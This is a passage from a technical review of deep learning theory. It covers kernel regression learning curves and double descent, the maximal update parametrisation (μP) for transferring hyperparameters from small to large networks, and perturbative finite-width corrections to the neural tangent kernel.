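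E = [Σ(1 − pᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²] × n/(n − Σpᵢ²).

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan had already derived an equivalent formula in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique that physicists invented for disordered materials. Neither derivation is a full proof for real data, because both simplify the patterns' randomness.

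In the example with 100 training examples, the last factor is 1.20. If the target consists of strong patterns with a total squared strength of 1 and there is no noise, the test error is 0.01. If the target consists of weak patterns instead, the error is 0.99, barely below the error of 1 from always outputting zero. With ten examples, the error for the weak target would be 1.16, which is worse than having no data, because the network fits strong patterns to data that weak patterns produced.

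The next table adds noise of variance 0.1 to the desired outputs and uses the strong target.

| Training examples | Strong patterns learned | Weak patterns learned | Last factor | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 0.6% | 1.18 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 91% | 9% | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 99% | 49% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 101 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 2.02 | 0.20 |

With 100 examples, the network fits every noisy output exactly, yet its test error is only 0.03 above the unavoidable 0.1. This overfitting does little harm because the noise is spread over a thousand weak patterns, whose contributions at a new input mostly cancel.

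More data then makes the network much worse. At 1,000 examples the error is a hundred times the noise, and by 2,000 it has fallen to 0.20. This pattern, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, is called double descent. The peak comes where the network has just enough patterns to fit every example, here at 1,010. Near that point it must use nearly all of each pattern to reproduce the noise, so it cannot spread the noise thinly. Beyond 1,010 examples it can no longer fit them all exactly and begins to average the noise out. Without noise this example would have no peak, although Canatar and colleagues show that parts of a target that a kernel cannot express act like noise.

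A ridge penalty removes most of the peak. It penalizes large learned functions, so the network does not fit the examples exactly. If the penalty has strength δ, the equation for κ becomes n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ. Setting δ = 1 in the case with 1,000 examples cuts the test error from 10.1 to 0.22. In a simplified case with equal eigenvalues, Canatar and colleagues find that the best penalty equals the noise variance.

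### Predictions for real images

Canatar and colleagues compared the formula with kernel regression on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The measured errors were close to the predicted curves, even though the derivation assumes very many examples. With few examples, the error varied noticeably between training sets, and the formula predicts only the average. The theory also explained why a wide network's kernel learns to tell 0 from 1 faster than 8 from 9. The eigenvalues were similar for the two tasks, but more of the 0-or-1 target lay in the strongest patterns. This makes Wolpert's alignment between a learner and its task concrete.

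The formula also matched real networks in some cases. Simon, Dickens and colleagues found good agreement for networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment the agreement lasted down to a width of 20, so the prediction can hold even when a network is far from infinitely wide. But when Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden neurons on a simple artificial task, the formula stopped matching once the training set was large enough, because the randomness of the finite network's initial weights had begun to add to the error. A later section examines this effect.

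These are predictions in a weak sense, because the researchers first had to compute the patterns numerically from a large sample of images and then use the labels to work out how the target divides among them. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaces the first computation with a formula. The formula applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which treat all directions in the input alike, such as the neural tangent kernel of a plain fully connected network.

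The formula uses only the variances γ₁, γ₂, … of the images along their main directions of variation and a coefficient cₖ, set by the kernel, for polynomials of degree k. The patterns are approximately Hermite polynomials, which are products of powers adjusted to be uncorrelated when the data are Gaussian. Each pattern's eigenvalue is cₖ times the matching product of variances, so x₁x₂ has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂. Low-degree patterns along high-variance directions therefore have the largest eigenvalues.

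Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and treat it elsewhere as a claim to test. Combined with the test-error formula, it predicted learning curves well on CIFAR-5m (a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers and ImageNet. They still estimate the target's strengths from labels, but they do not need to build the kernel table. The coefficients must fall quickly with degree, the data must be "Gaussian enough" and, for some kernels, the data must also vary in many directions. Oddly, complicated photographs meet the Gaussian condition better than MNIST or ordinary tables of data, where the predictions are worse. This goes a small way toward answering the complaint that deep learning lacks a theory of data, since a short summary of the images is enough for this one kind of learner.

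### Ridge regression and the chatbot headlines

With unlimited data and a ridge penalty of strength κ, the fit would contain exactly the fraction λ/(λ + κ) of each pattern. So training on 100 examples with no penalty gives, on average, the same function as training on unlimited examples with a penalty of 0.1. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) builds a general method on this equivalence.

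In physics, "renormalisation" means absorbing small-scale fluctuations into a changed value of a parameter in a simpler description. In regression, the fluctuations come from having a finite training set, and the parameter that changes is the ridge penalty. The S-transform, a tool from random matrix theory, gives the factor by which the penalty grows. In the case above with 1,000 examples and δ = 1, the penalty per example is 0.001 and κ is 0.0038, so the factor is 3.8. The test error is the training error times the square of this factor, which is about 14 here, so estimating the factor from the training data also gives an estimate of the test error.

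Atanasov and colleagues also apply the method to random feature models, which have a hidden layer of fixed random neurons and in which only the output weights are trained. Here, double descent also appears as the number of neurons grows while the training set stays fixed, so a model well past the peak can have lower test error than a smaller one near it.

In May 2026 the press presented this work as an explanation of chatbots. The headline of Spektrum's *ChatGPT, Claude und Co* said the puzzle of AI language models was solved, though the article describes only a possible explanation. Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* states that the model is ridge regression. The researchers' own announcement, Pehlevan Group's *A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026), has a suitably modest title.

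The model shows that a learner can fit noise exactly and still predict well, and that this doesn't depend on anything specific to deep learning. It cannot show that language models succeed for the same reason, because their features change during training and nobody has derived the formula for them. Language models also learn from more fragments of text than they have weights, so it isn't clear that they count as having more weights than data. Spektrum reports that fluctuations in the training data stabilise learning. In the model, these fluctuations do raise the effective penalty, but they also cause the scatter that made the error a hundred times the noise at 1,000 examples.

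### When the features need to change

Suppose an input has 1,000 components of equal variance and the target is the square of one weighted combination of them, with its average subtracted. A rotation-invariant kernel treats every direction alike, so it gives the same eigenvalue to about 500,000 quadratic patterns, which share the available units of learning equally. With 50,000 examples, the network can learn at most 10% of the target, although 1,000 numbers are enough to specify the combination. A network that could align its neurons with that combination would not have to learn all the other quadratic patterns as well.

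*Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) likewise concludes from earlier proofs that the neural tangent kernel does no better than a polynomial kernel and cannot adapt to a target that depends on only a few directions. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also examines such shortcomings. The disadvantage is smaller if the inputs vary more along the relevant direction than along the others. By Karkada and colleagues' formula, ten times the variance along a direction makes the eigenvalue for the square of that coordinate a hundred times larger. Ghorbani and others worked out a similar case in 2020, with groups of directions of different sizes.

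Parity is even harder to learn. Simon, Dickens and colleagues calculate that, for any rotation-invariant kernel, the number of examples needed to learn the parity of d bits grows exponentially with d. For 31 bits, reducing the mean squared error to 0.25 takes at least 537 million examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. The calculation is not fully rigorous because it combines the exact sharing rule with the approximate formula for each pattern's share.

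The premise about step size also matters in practice. In *Is deeper better?* (2020), the test error of trained networks approached the kernel's only when the learning rate was small enough, and at larger rates the networks changed their features. In one comparison, a seven-layer network beat a one-layer network at small learning rates, but the one-layer network won when each used its best rate, so someone relying on the fixed-feature theory would have chosen the wrong depth.

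Some of the theory's predictions still hold when a network learns its features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the feature-learning regime and found that the networks learned polynomials in the order of the kernel's eigenvalues. But the time to learn a pattern with eigenvalue λ was proportional to 1/√λ, rather than 1/λ as with a fixed kernel, so patterns with small eigenvalues were delayed much less.

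Fine-tuning, or training an existing network a little further on a new task, is a more favourable case because the network already has useful features. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked why a language model with at least a hundred million weights can learn from a few dozen examples without overfitting. They extended the kernel theory to Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved as if the kernel were fixed when they phrased the task as predicting a missing word, which resembles what the model had already learned to do. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites similar findings for image models and estimates which training examples help by using kernel regression in place of fine-tuning, because it needs less computation.

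These studies compute the kernel from the trained model's weights rather than from random ones. The theory can therefore describe how a language model uses its features during fine-tuning, but it assumes those features rather than deriving them from the original training.

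## Very wide networks that learn features: transferring settings from small models to large ones

Features freeze in very wide networks because the network divides its output by the square root of the width, not because of the width alone. If it divides by the width itself, and the learning rate grows to match, the features keep changing however wide the network is. Researchers extended this observation to deep networks and obtained a practical rule for tuning a small model and converting its settings for a large one.

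### How far each neuron has to move

As the previous section showed, when a network divides the sum of n neurons' contributions by √n, each contribution needs to shift by only about 1/√n (0.01 for 10,000 neurons) to change the output by 1. If the network divides by n instead, each contribution needs to shift by about 1.

Dividing by n also shrinks the output's derivative with respect to each weight to about 1/n, so gradient descent needs a learning rate proportional to n to move the weights by about 1. Raising the learning rate while still dividing by √n would not work, because in a network of 10,000 neurons, moving every weight by about 1 would change the output by about 100.

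A network with linear neurons shows the difference exactly. Let f(x) be the average of aᵢwᵢx over n neurons, let the target be sx, and let the inputs have variance 1. Gradient flow, with the learning rate scaled as above, gives every neuron the equations

da/dt = w(s − u) and dw/dt = a(s − u),

where u is the average of aᵢwᵢ. These are the equations of the two-layer linear network again, except that u now depends on the whole population and no single neuron can noticeably affect it.

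Each neuron is a point with coordinates a and w. If the weights start as independent random numbers of variance 1, the points form a round cloud. Training stretches the cloud along the line a = w by a factor g and squeezes it by the same factor perpendicular to that line, so u = (g² − 1/g²)/2. For s = 1, training ends at g = 1.55. If the network divides by √n instead, with 10,000 neurons, the same calculation (ignoring the random initial output) gives g = 1.005, so this network also fits the target, but its neurons change very little.

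The output scale also matters in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its neurons grew and turned towards the directions of the three neurons in the smaller one. When the output was multiplied by 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

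### The mean-field description

The moving cloud is an example of a mean-field description. In general, let ρ be the distribution of the neurons' weights z, and let c(x; z) be the contribution of a neuron with weights z. The output f(x) is the average of c(x; z) over ρ, and each neuron moves at the rate

dz/dt = −average over the data of (f(x) − y) ∇c(x; z).

The number of neurons no longer appears in the equations. Simon and colleagues trace this approach to work published around 2018 by Mei and others, by Chizat and Bach, and by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden. The single number g described the whole distribution when the neurons were linear, but nonlinear neurons usually allow no such shortcut, so researchers have to simulate the equations.

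This description covers one hidden layer, and repeating it in deeper layers fails. A neuron in a second hidden layer adds up n inputs with random weights. If it divides the sum by n, the random terms average out to almost nothing. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, point out that such a network stays at its initial function during training.

The remedy is to scale the initial weights and their changes differently. The initial weights are unrelated to the inputs, so n terms of size 1/√n add up to about 1. The changes are correlated with the inputs, which helped produce them, so n terms of size 1/n also add up to about 1. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the weights start at about 0.01 and need to change by only about 0.0001. Changing each weight by 1% can therefore change a neuron's total by about as much as its original size.

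### Sorting the possible scalings

Yang and Hu considered every scheme that scales each layer's multiplier, each layer's initial weights and the overall learning rate by powers of the width. As the width grows, training diverges under some schemes and leaves the network's function unchanged under others. They proved that each remaining scheme either changes the features or trains with a fixed kernel, but not both.

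To prove this, they wrote out an entire training run as a list of matrix multiplications and functions applied to one neuron at a time. In a very wide layer, the neurons' values behave like independent draws from a single distribution, and a theorem shows how to update that distribution at each line of the list. The method handles ordinary gradient descent steps without needing gradient flow. It assumes that the number of steps stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, and the classification also assumes one of two kinds of smooth nonlinear function.

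The usual scheme, the default in common software, gives all layers the same learning rate. That rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to prevent a blow-up as the width n grows, and the features of the infinitely wide network then stay fixed during training. Pretraining such a network would be pointless, because its features would be no better than random ones. Real networks with default settings do learn features, but only because their width is finite.

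Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scheme. They calculated its infinite-width limit for Word2Vec, an early method of representing words as lists of numbers. On word analogies, the limit outperformed both the fixed-kernel network and finite-width networks, whose performance approached the limit's as they grew wider. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to Adam and similar learning rules.

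The following table shows how each setting depends on the width n under μP (Yang et al., 2022, *Tensor Programs V*).

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | constant | n | constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

The column for Adam is the easiest to explain, because Adam rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate. A neuron in a hidden layer or the output layer adds up n changes, so each change must be of size 1/n. An input-layer neuron adds up a fixed number of inputs, so its weights can move by the same amount at any width. The output layer's initial weights are smaller than in the usual scheme, which gives them a variance of 1/n, so the output starts near zero.

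### Tuning a small model for a large one

If a network's behaviour approaches a limit as it gets wider, its best settings should too. An engineer can then tune a network of width 256 and convert the settings for one 16 times wider, of width 4,096. With Adam, the input layer keeps its learning rate, and the engineer divides the rates for the hidden and output layers by 16. The variance of the initial weights falls by a factor of 16 in the hidden layers and 256 in the output layer.

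Yang and colleagues first checked this on small photographs. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the usual scheme, but hardly moved under μP. Their largest test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion weights. They tried random combinations of settings on a smaller version with about 40 million weights, then used the best combination to train the full model. The search used 7% as much computation as training the full model once.

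The resulting model reached a loss of 1.98 on text held out from training, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with the original settings. It did about as well on a set of language tasks as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. But the paper reports two flaws in the comparison with the retrained model. That model mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic because training had kept failing without it. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the settings.

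Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller, cleaner test on translation. With the same computing budget, they either tuned the full model directly or tuned a copy a quarter as wide and moved its settings to the full model. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The lower quartile differed more, at 35.27 against 33.62, so transfer mainly protected against an unlucky search. When they transferred settings without μP, training diverged.

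### Why ordinary widths are wide enough

Transfer is only useful if the small model is much worse than the large one, since otherwise nobody would train the large one. The best learning rate therefore has to settle at widths where the loss is still improving. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle, because a proof about infinite width does not establish which of the two settles first.

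The linear network above gives part of the answer. If it starts with output near zero and takes one gradient descent step with learning rate ηn, its output moves by about ηm times the error, where m is the average of a² + w². The best η is therefore about 1/m, which is 0.5 at infinite width, where m is 2. At width 256, m typically differs from 2 by about 6%, so using that network's best η in a very wide network leaves about 6% of the error, or only 0.4% of the squared error.

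Under the usual scheme, the same step in a network of width n moves the output by about n times the learning rate, so the best rate is about 1/n. Using the best rate for width 256 at width 10,000 would move the output 39 times as far as intended.

The squaring holds more generally because the loss is nearly flat around its best learning rate. Suppose the best rate, on a logarithmic scale, approaches its limit like n^(−β), and the loss approaches its limit like n^(−α). The penalty for using a small model's rate then shrinks like n^(−2β). In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues proposed calling transfer "fast" when this penalty shrinks at least as quickly as the loss approaches its limit. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) expresses this condition as α ≤ 2β, if the curvature around the best rate does not change with width.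 The linear example can't test the condition because extra width hardly improves its loss.

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof of learning rate transfer across widths. He showed that the best learning rate converges as width grows in deep linear networks under μP. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) notes that convergence alone does not make transfer fast, and that training larger models for longer adds a further difficulty. For nonlinear networks, Simon and colleagues report evidence that a few measures of curvature settle quickly as width grows and roughly determine the best settings. It remains to be explained why those measures settle so early.

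### Adding depth

In most very deep networks, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. The total would grow without limit as layers were added, so each contribution must be scaled down. Simon and colleagues describe two limits for a network of L layers. Scaling each contribution by 1/√L makes the total follow a random walk from layer to layer, while scaling by 1/L makes it change smoothly.

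The counting argument also applies here. If training shifts the contributions of 100 layers in the same useful direction, then to change their sum by about 1, each layer's output has to change by about 0.1 under the 1/√L rule and by about 1 under the 1/L rule. Under the 1/√L rule, the features inside each layer therefore change less in deeper networks.

In 2025, Dey and colleagues proposed CompleteP, a rule for transferring settings across depth. According to *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026), the rule requires a stable start, stable changes to the features, and training outside the fixed-feature regime. By the count above, the last requirement favours 1/L. But Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more, although transformers, the networks behind most language models, reach qualitatively different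 solutions in the two limits.

The evidence for transfer across depth is weaker than for width. *DistP* (2026) adapts the rules to training in which several machines update separate copies of a model and then average them. Learning rates transferred across depth under the adapted rules, but they also roughly transferred under the usual scheme, which had a higher loss. The paper predicts that the usual scheme will fail in networks deeper than those tested. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether settings transfer across depth at all.

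### Weight decay and other explanations

The derivation of μP assumes that changes to a hidden layer's weights align with its inputs while the weights themselves do not. Under this assumption, a 1% change in the weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs should change its output by about 100%. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) took measurements in language models and found that the assumption held only briefly. The ratio of the relative output change to the relative weight change soon fell to about 1, whatever the width. Wide and narrow layers then needed relative weight changes of the same size, whereas μP prescribes smaller ones for wide layers.

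One reason is that each training step combines the gradients from many examples. Kosson and colleagues used about a million fragments of text per step to train layers with at most 6,144 inputs. In a simple random model with these numbers, the other examples contribute about 13 times as much to a step's effect on one example as that example does itself, and their contribution does not line up with the example's own input.

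Learning rates still transferred well when training included the right form of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With Adam, a step moves a weight by about the learning rate η, and decay shrinks the weight by a fraction ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. If the steps are random, they add η² to the squared weight on average, and decay removes 2ηλ times the squared weight. Growth and decay balance when the squared weight is η/(2λ), so each step then changes the weight by a fraction √(2ηλ) of its size.

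In the long run, the size of relative changes depends on the learning rate η and the weight decay λ only through their product, ηλ. In the version of weight decay that works, when the network is made 16 times wider, η is divided by 16 and λ is multiplied by 16. The product is unchanged, so relative changes end up the same size at both widths, and weight decay has cancelled μP's scaling. When Kosson and colleagues kept λ fixed instead, the wide network kept the smaller relative changes that μP prescribes, and transfer was poor in longer runs.

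They conclude that μP mainly helps at the start of training, where it acts as a learning-rate warmup, a period of small steps before full-sized ones. An explicit warmup could sometimes replace μP's scaling, though it needed tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates.

Kalra and Barkeshli attribute μP's advantage to the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each fragment of text. They compared μP with a standard scheme that differed from it in four ways, and tried all 16 combinations of those differences. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate to its μP value was enough for the standard scheme to transfer about as well as μP. Lowering that rate in μP brought back unstable training.

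These findings are compatible, because each study held fixed what the other varied. Kalra and Barkeshli's standard scheme already scaled the hidden layers' learning rate by 1/n, the rule Kosson and colleagues questioned. Kosson and colleagues never lowered the embedding layer's learning rate. The embedding result also fits the original theory, since Yang and colleagues had warned that a learning rate low enough for the other layers would leave word embeddings almost untrained in a wide model. The weight-decay result fits the theory less well, because it shows that the theory's reason for scaling the hidden layers' learning rate stops applying early in training.

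### Whether the theory was needed

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a notable achievement of modern deep learning theory, and companies seem to use it. Kosson and colleagues, who have no reason to promote μP, report that published recipes for several language models, including Falcon's and Cohere's, use variants of it. They also mention signs that xAI used it for Grok-2, and that Meta used a similar in-house method for Llama 4. This is better evidence than the conflicting claims from engineers and Imbue described earlier.

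The earlier objection was that engineers could have found the rules by experiment or from a toy model. Engineers do fit curves to the best learning rates of small models and extrapolate them, but Kalra and Barkeshli note that this requires compute-heavy searches and may fail outside the range of the fit. A curve for one overall learning rate would also leave the embedding problem unsolved, because no single rate can solve it. Someone might have found the separate rates by trial and error, but according to Yang and colleagues, engineers had long guessed large models' settings from small ones with inconsistent results.

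The toy-model objection is stronger. The one-step calculation above shows why the usual scheme overshoots, and Yang and colleagues explain μP with a nearly identical example, so most of the rule needs very little mathematics. A toy model is still a derivation from stated premises, however, so the objection weakens the case for elaborate theorems but not for theory. The theorems add a proof that every scheme in the family gives either fixed features or changing ones. Their practical value is less clear, because Kosson and colleagues cite work by Everett and others in which ordinary initialisation with a separate learning rate for each layer transferred at least as well as μP.

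μP still seems to be the theory's main practical success, even though the original explanation covers only part of why it works. The success is limited because the table gives the power of n in each setting but not the constant in front, which engineers still have to find by tuning the small model. Simon and colleagues compare such results to the Reynolds number, which lets an engineer predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without solving for the flow.

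Nothing in the table depends on the data either. The powers of n are the same whether a network is learning to translate German or to classify photographs, so we cannot use them to predict which features it will learn. The equations for the infinitely wide network include the data and determine its features, but outside special cases the only way to find those features is to compute the training step by step.

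## Networks of finite width: accounting for interactions between neurons

In an infinitely wide network, no single neuron noticeably affects the rest, so theorists only need to track the population as a whole. In a layer of a few hundred neurons, the kernel varies between random initialisations and changes during training, and each change alters how the network responds to later errors. To predict how such a network behaves, theorists have to account for the interactions between neurons, a many-body problem that infinite width lets them avoid.

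### An endless chain of equations

The equation for the outputs in the fixed-feature theory, df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xⱼ)eⱼ, is exact at any width, but it doesn't tell us how the neural tangent kernel K changes. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, worked this out. The kernel depends on the weights, and the weights move in response to the errors, so the chain rule gives

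dK(x₁, x₂)/dt = −Σ K₃(x₁, x₂, xⱼ) eⱼ.

The new quantity K₃ takes three inputs and measures how much a correction at xⱼ changes the influence x₁ and x₂ have on each other. But K₃ also depends on the weights, so its rate of change contains a four-input quantity K₄, whose rate of change contains K₅, and so on without end. This chain of equations is called the neural tangent hierarchy. Every equation is correct, but stopping after any finite number of them leaves the next quantity in the chain unknown.

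Linear neurons are an exception. Take the network from the previous section with output (1/√n)Σ aᵢwᵢx, and train it on one example with input 1 and desired output s. Let u be its output on that example and k its kernel there, which is the average of a² + w² over the neurons. Then K₃ = 4u/n and K₄ = 4k/n. The four-input quantity is a multiple of the kernel, so the chain loops back on itself and leaves two equations:

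du/dt = k(s − u) and dk/dt = (4/n)u(s − u).

These equations keep k² − 4u²/n constant. Suppose u starts at 0 and k starts at 2, which is the average value of k for random weights of variance 1. Training then ends with k = 2√(1 + s²/n). For s = 1, the kernel grows by only 0.5% in a network with 100 neurons, but by 41% in a network with one. With nonlinear neurons, each level generally introduces new quantities, so the chain of equations doesn't close.

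The theory of gases has a similar chain of equations. The force on a molecule depends on where its neighbours are, so the equation for the distribution of single molecules contains the distribution of pairs. The equation for pairs contains the distribution of triples, and so on up to the whole gas. Ludwig Boltzmann's equation of 1872 in effect stops at the first equation by assuming that two molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities, which makes the pair distribution a product of two single-molecule distributions. The assumption works in a dilute gas, where colliding molecules have rarely collided with each other before, but fails in a liquid, where the same neighbours keep colliding.

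Huang and Yau cut their chain differently, by holding one of the quantities, Kₚ, at its initial value, which assumes that the next one, Kₚ₊₁, is too small to matter. The kernel can still change during training unless it is the quantity held fixed, in which case the result is the fixed-feature theory. In a network with n neurons per layer, they prove that Kᵣ is at most about n^(1 − r/2), ignoring logarithms, so K₄ is at most about 1/n and K₆ about 1/n². They also prove that the kernel changes at a rate of about 1/n early in training. Experiments had suggested this rate, but earlier proofs had only shown that the change is at most about 1/√n.

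The proof assumes gradient flow, a squared loss, smooth neurons, a fixed depth and training inputs where any small subset is linearly independent. The neglected terms add up over time, so the proof guarantees the approximation only for a limited time, which is longer in wider networks. With P training examples, the guarantee lasts until the loss is nearly zero if the width is well above P^3.5 when the kernel is frozen, or well above P³ when K₃ is frozen. For 1,000 examples, even the second condition means more than a billion neurons per layer. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the approximation may work at ordinary widths, though the proof doesn't show this.

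### The leading correction

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, arrived at the same chain at about the same time. They used it for perturbation theory, which starts from a problem with a known solution and adds corrections in order of size. The known solution is the infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel, and the small quantity that sets the size of the corrections is 1/n.

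They propose a rule that bounds how an average over initialisations scales with the width n. The average is of a product of m factors, each an output of the network or one of its derivatives. Two factors are linked if they contain derivatives with respect to the same weight, summed over all the weights. Each linked group with an even number of factors counts as 1, and each group with an odd number, including a factor on its own, counts as ½. The average is then at most of order n raised to the total count minus m/2. The kernel is one linked pair, so its power is 1 − 1 = 0. Its rate of change has four factors, three linked and one alone, so its power is ½ + ½ − 2 = −1.

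The rule is a conjecture in general, but Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer of smooth neurons, and for a special case of neurons that replace negative inputs with zero. They also measured six averages in networks with three hidden layers, at widths from 128 to 8,192. The kernel's rate of change shrank as the width n grew, with fitted exponents of −0.98, −1.03 and −1.01 for three types of neuron. Another average shrank like 1/n² for two of these types, faster than the rule's 1/n, so the rule gives only an upper limit on the size of the effect.

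By this rule, K₅ and everything after it can be dropped at order 1/n. K₄ then stays constant, and the errors can be taken from the infinite-width theory. Calling those errors ēⱼ(t), the change in the kernel by time t is

ΔK(x, x′; t) = −∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ K₃(x, x′, xⱼ) ēⱼ(t₁) dt₁ + ∫₀ᵗ ∫₀^t₁ Σⱼₗ K₄(x, x′, xⱼ, xₗ) ēⱼ(t₁) ēₗ(t₂) dt₂ dt₁,

with K₃ and K₄ at their initial values. The first term adds up the effect of every error on the kernel, as if K₃ stayed constant. The second term allows for the change in K₃ during training. Putting the corrected kernel back into the equation for the outputs gives the 1/n correction to the network's predictions.

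For the linear network above, K₃ starts at zero and K₄ is 8/n, so the formula gives a final kernel of 2 + s²/n. The table compares this with the exact answer.

| s²/n | Infinite width | With leading correction | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 6.63 |

In the last row, the correction makes the prediction worse. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the full series converges only if s² is at most n. A large target can therefore make the series diverge even in a wide network, since the neurons have to change a lot to reach it.

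### Depth divided by width

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, applies perturbation theory to the whole distribution of trained networks. Each random initialisation leads to a different trained function f*, and the book expands the probability of each function as

p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

The first term, p₀, is the infinite-width result, a Gaussian distribution. Calculating it requires only the network's initial output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights. The term p₁ also requires the second and third derivatives. Unlike p₀, it accounts for changing features and depends on the details of the learning algorithm.

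The book finds that in networks without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, the relative size of successive terms depends on the ratio of depth to width, r = L/n. We can see why by following a signal through an untrained network whose neurons replace negative inputs with zero. Let the signal be the variance of the inputs to a layer's neurons, and let the initial weights have variance 2/n, the usual choice. Each layer multiplies the signal by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the variance of the signal, relative to its squared mean, is (1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1. In a large network this is close to

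e^(5r) − 1 = 5r + 12.5r² + 20.8r³ + …

At r = 0.01, for example in a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, the relative variance is 0.051 and the leading term gives 0.050. The signal typically differs from its mean by about 23%. At r = 1, the relative variance is 147 but the leading term gives 5, and each of the next two terms is larger than the one before. Even the mean is misleading at this point, because a few networks with very large signals dominate it, and the typical network's signal is less than a tenth of the mean.

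In this example the second term becomes larger than the first at r = 0.4, so the leading correction is accurate only well below that. The exact point depends on the neurons and on the quantity measured. The book describes three regimes in general terms. As r approaches zero, the infinite-width theory is adequate. When r is small but not zero, the leading correction is accurate. When r is much larger than 1, networks behave chaotically and vary so much between initialisations that no such description is possible. The book argues that most practical networks have small ratios. The largest version of GPT-3, for instance, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of about 0.008. It also has skip connections, which the book shows can make larger ratios workable.

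A small ratio limits only one source of error. As the linear example showed, the expansion can also fail because training has to change the features a lot.

### Calculating the corrections with diagrams

Deriving these corrections for nonlinear networks takes long calculations. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, shorten them with a method from particle physics in which each diagram stands for one term in a sum. To find an average, they draw a point for each quantity in it and connect the points in every way the rules allow. Each junction carries a known power of 1/n, so diagrams whose terms are too small can be left out. The rules then turn each remaining diagram into a formula made of Gaussian averages.

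The resulting method calculates the corrections in one layer from those in the layer before. The leading correction to the average kernel, which Guillen and colleagues believe nobody had derived before, requires only five diagrams. They compared the corrected kernel with the average over 100,000 randomly initialised four-layer networks at each of several widths. The two agreed closely at widths of about 20 and above, so the correction can be useful in layers far too narrow for infinite-width theory.

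They also prove that for neurons that replace negative inputs with zero, the average kernel between an input and itself needs no correction at any width. The same holds for the signal calculation, because each layer's random factor has a mean of exactly 1 at any width. Individual networks still vary around that average, and the average kernel between two different inputs does need correcting.

At infinite width, one critical value of the weights' initial variance keeps the kernel from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth. Guillen and colleagues also prove that the same value works at finite width, and they confirmed it in networks of up to 30 layers with 200 neurons each. Their method so far covers only fully connected networks. The tests used untrained networks, although the diagram rules include the higher derivatives needed for the leading correction to training.

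### Dynamical mean-field theory

The expansions above start from fixed features, so they suit networks whose features change only a little. Dynamical mean-field theory can instead start from an infinitely wide network that learns features. Physicists developed the method for disordered magnets, and in 2022 Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan applied it to the training of deep networks. Huang and Deng make it central to their review because it follows features as they change.

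For each hidden layer, the theory tracks a table of averages, each defined for two examples and two moments in training. Each entry is the product of a neuron's activity on the first example at the first moment and its activity on the second example at the second moment, averaged over all neurons in the layer. A similar table describes the gradients that travel back through the layer.

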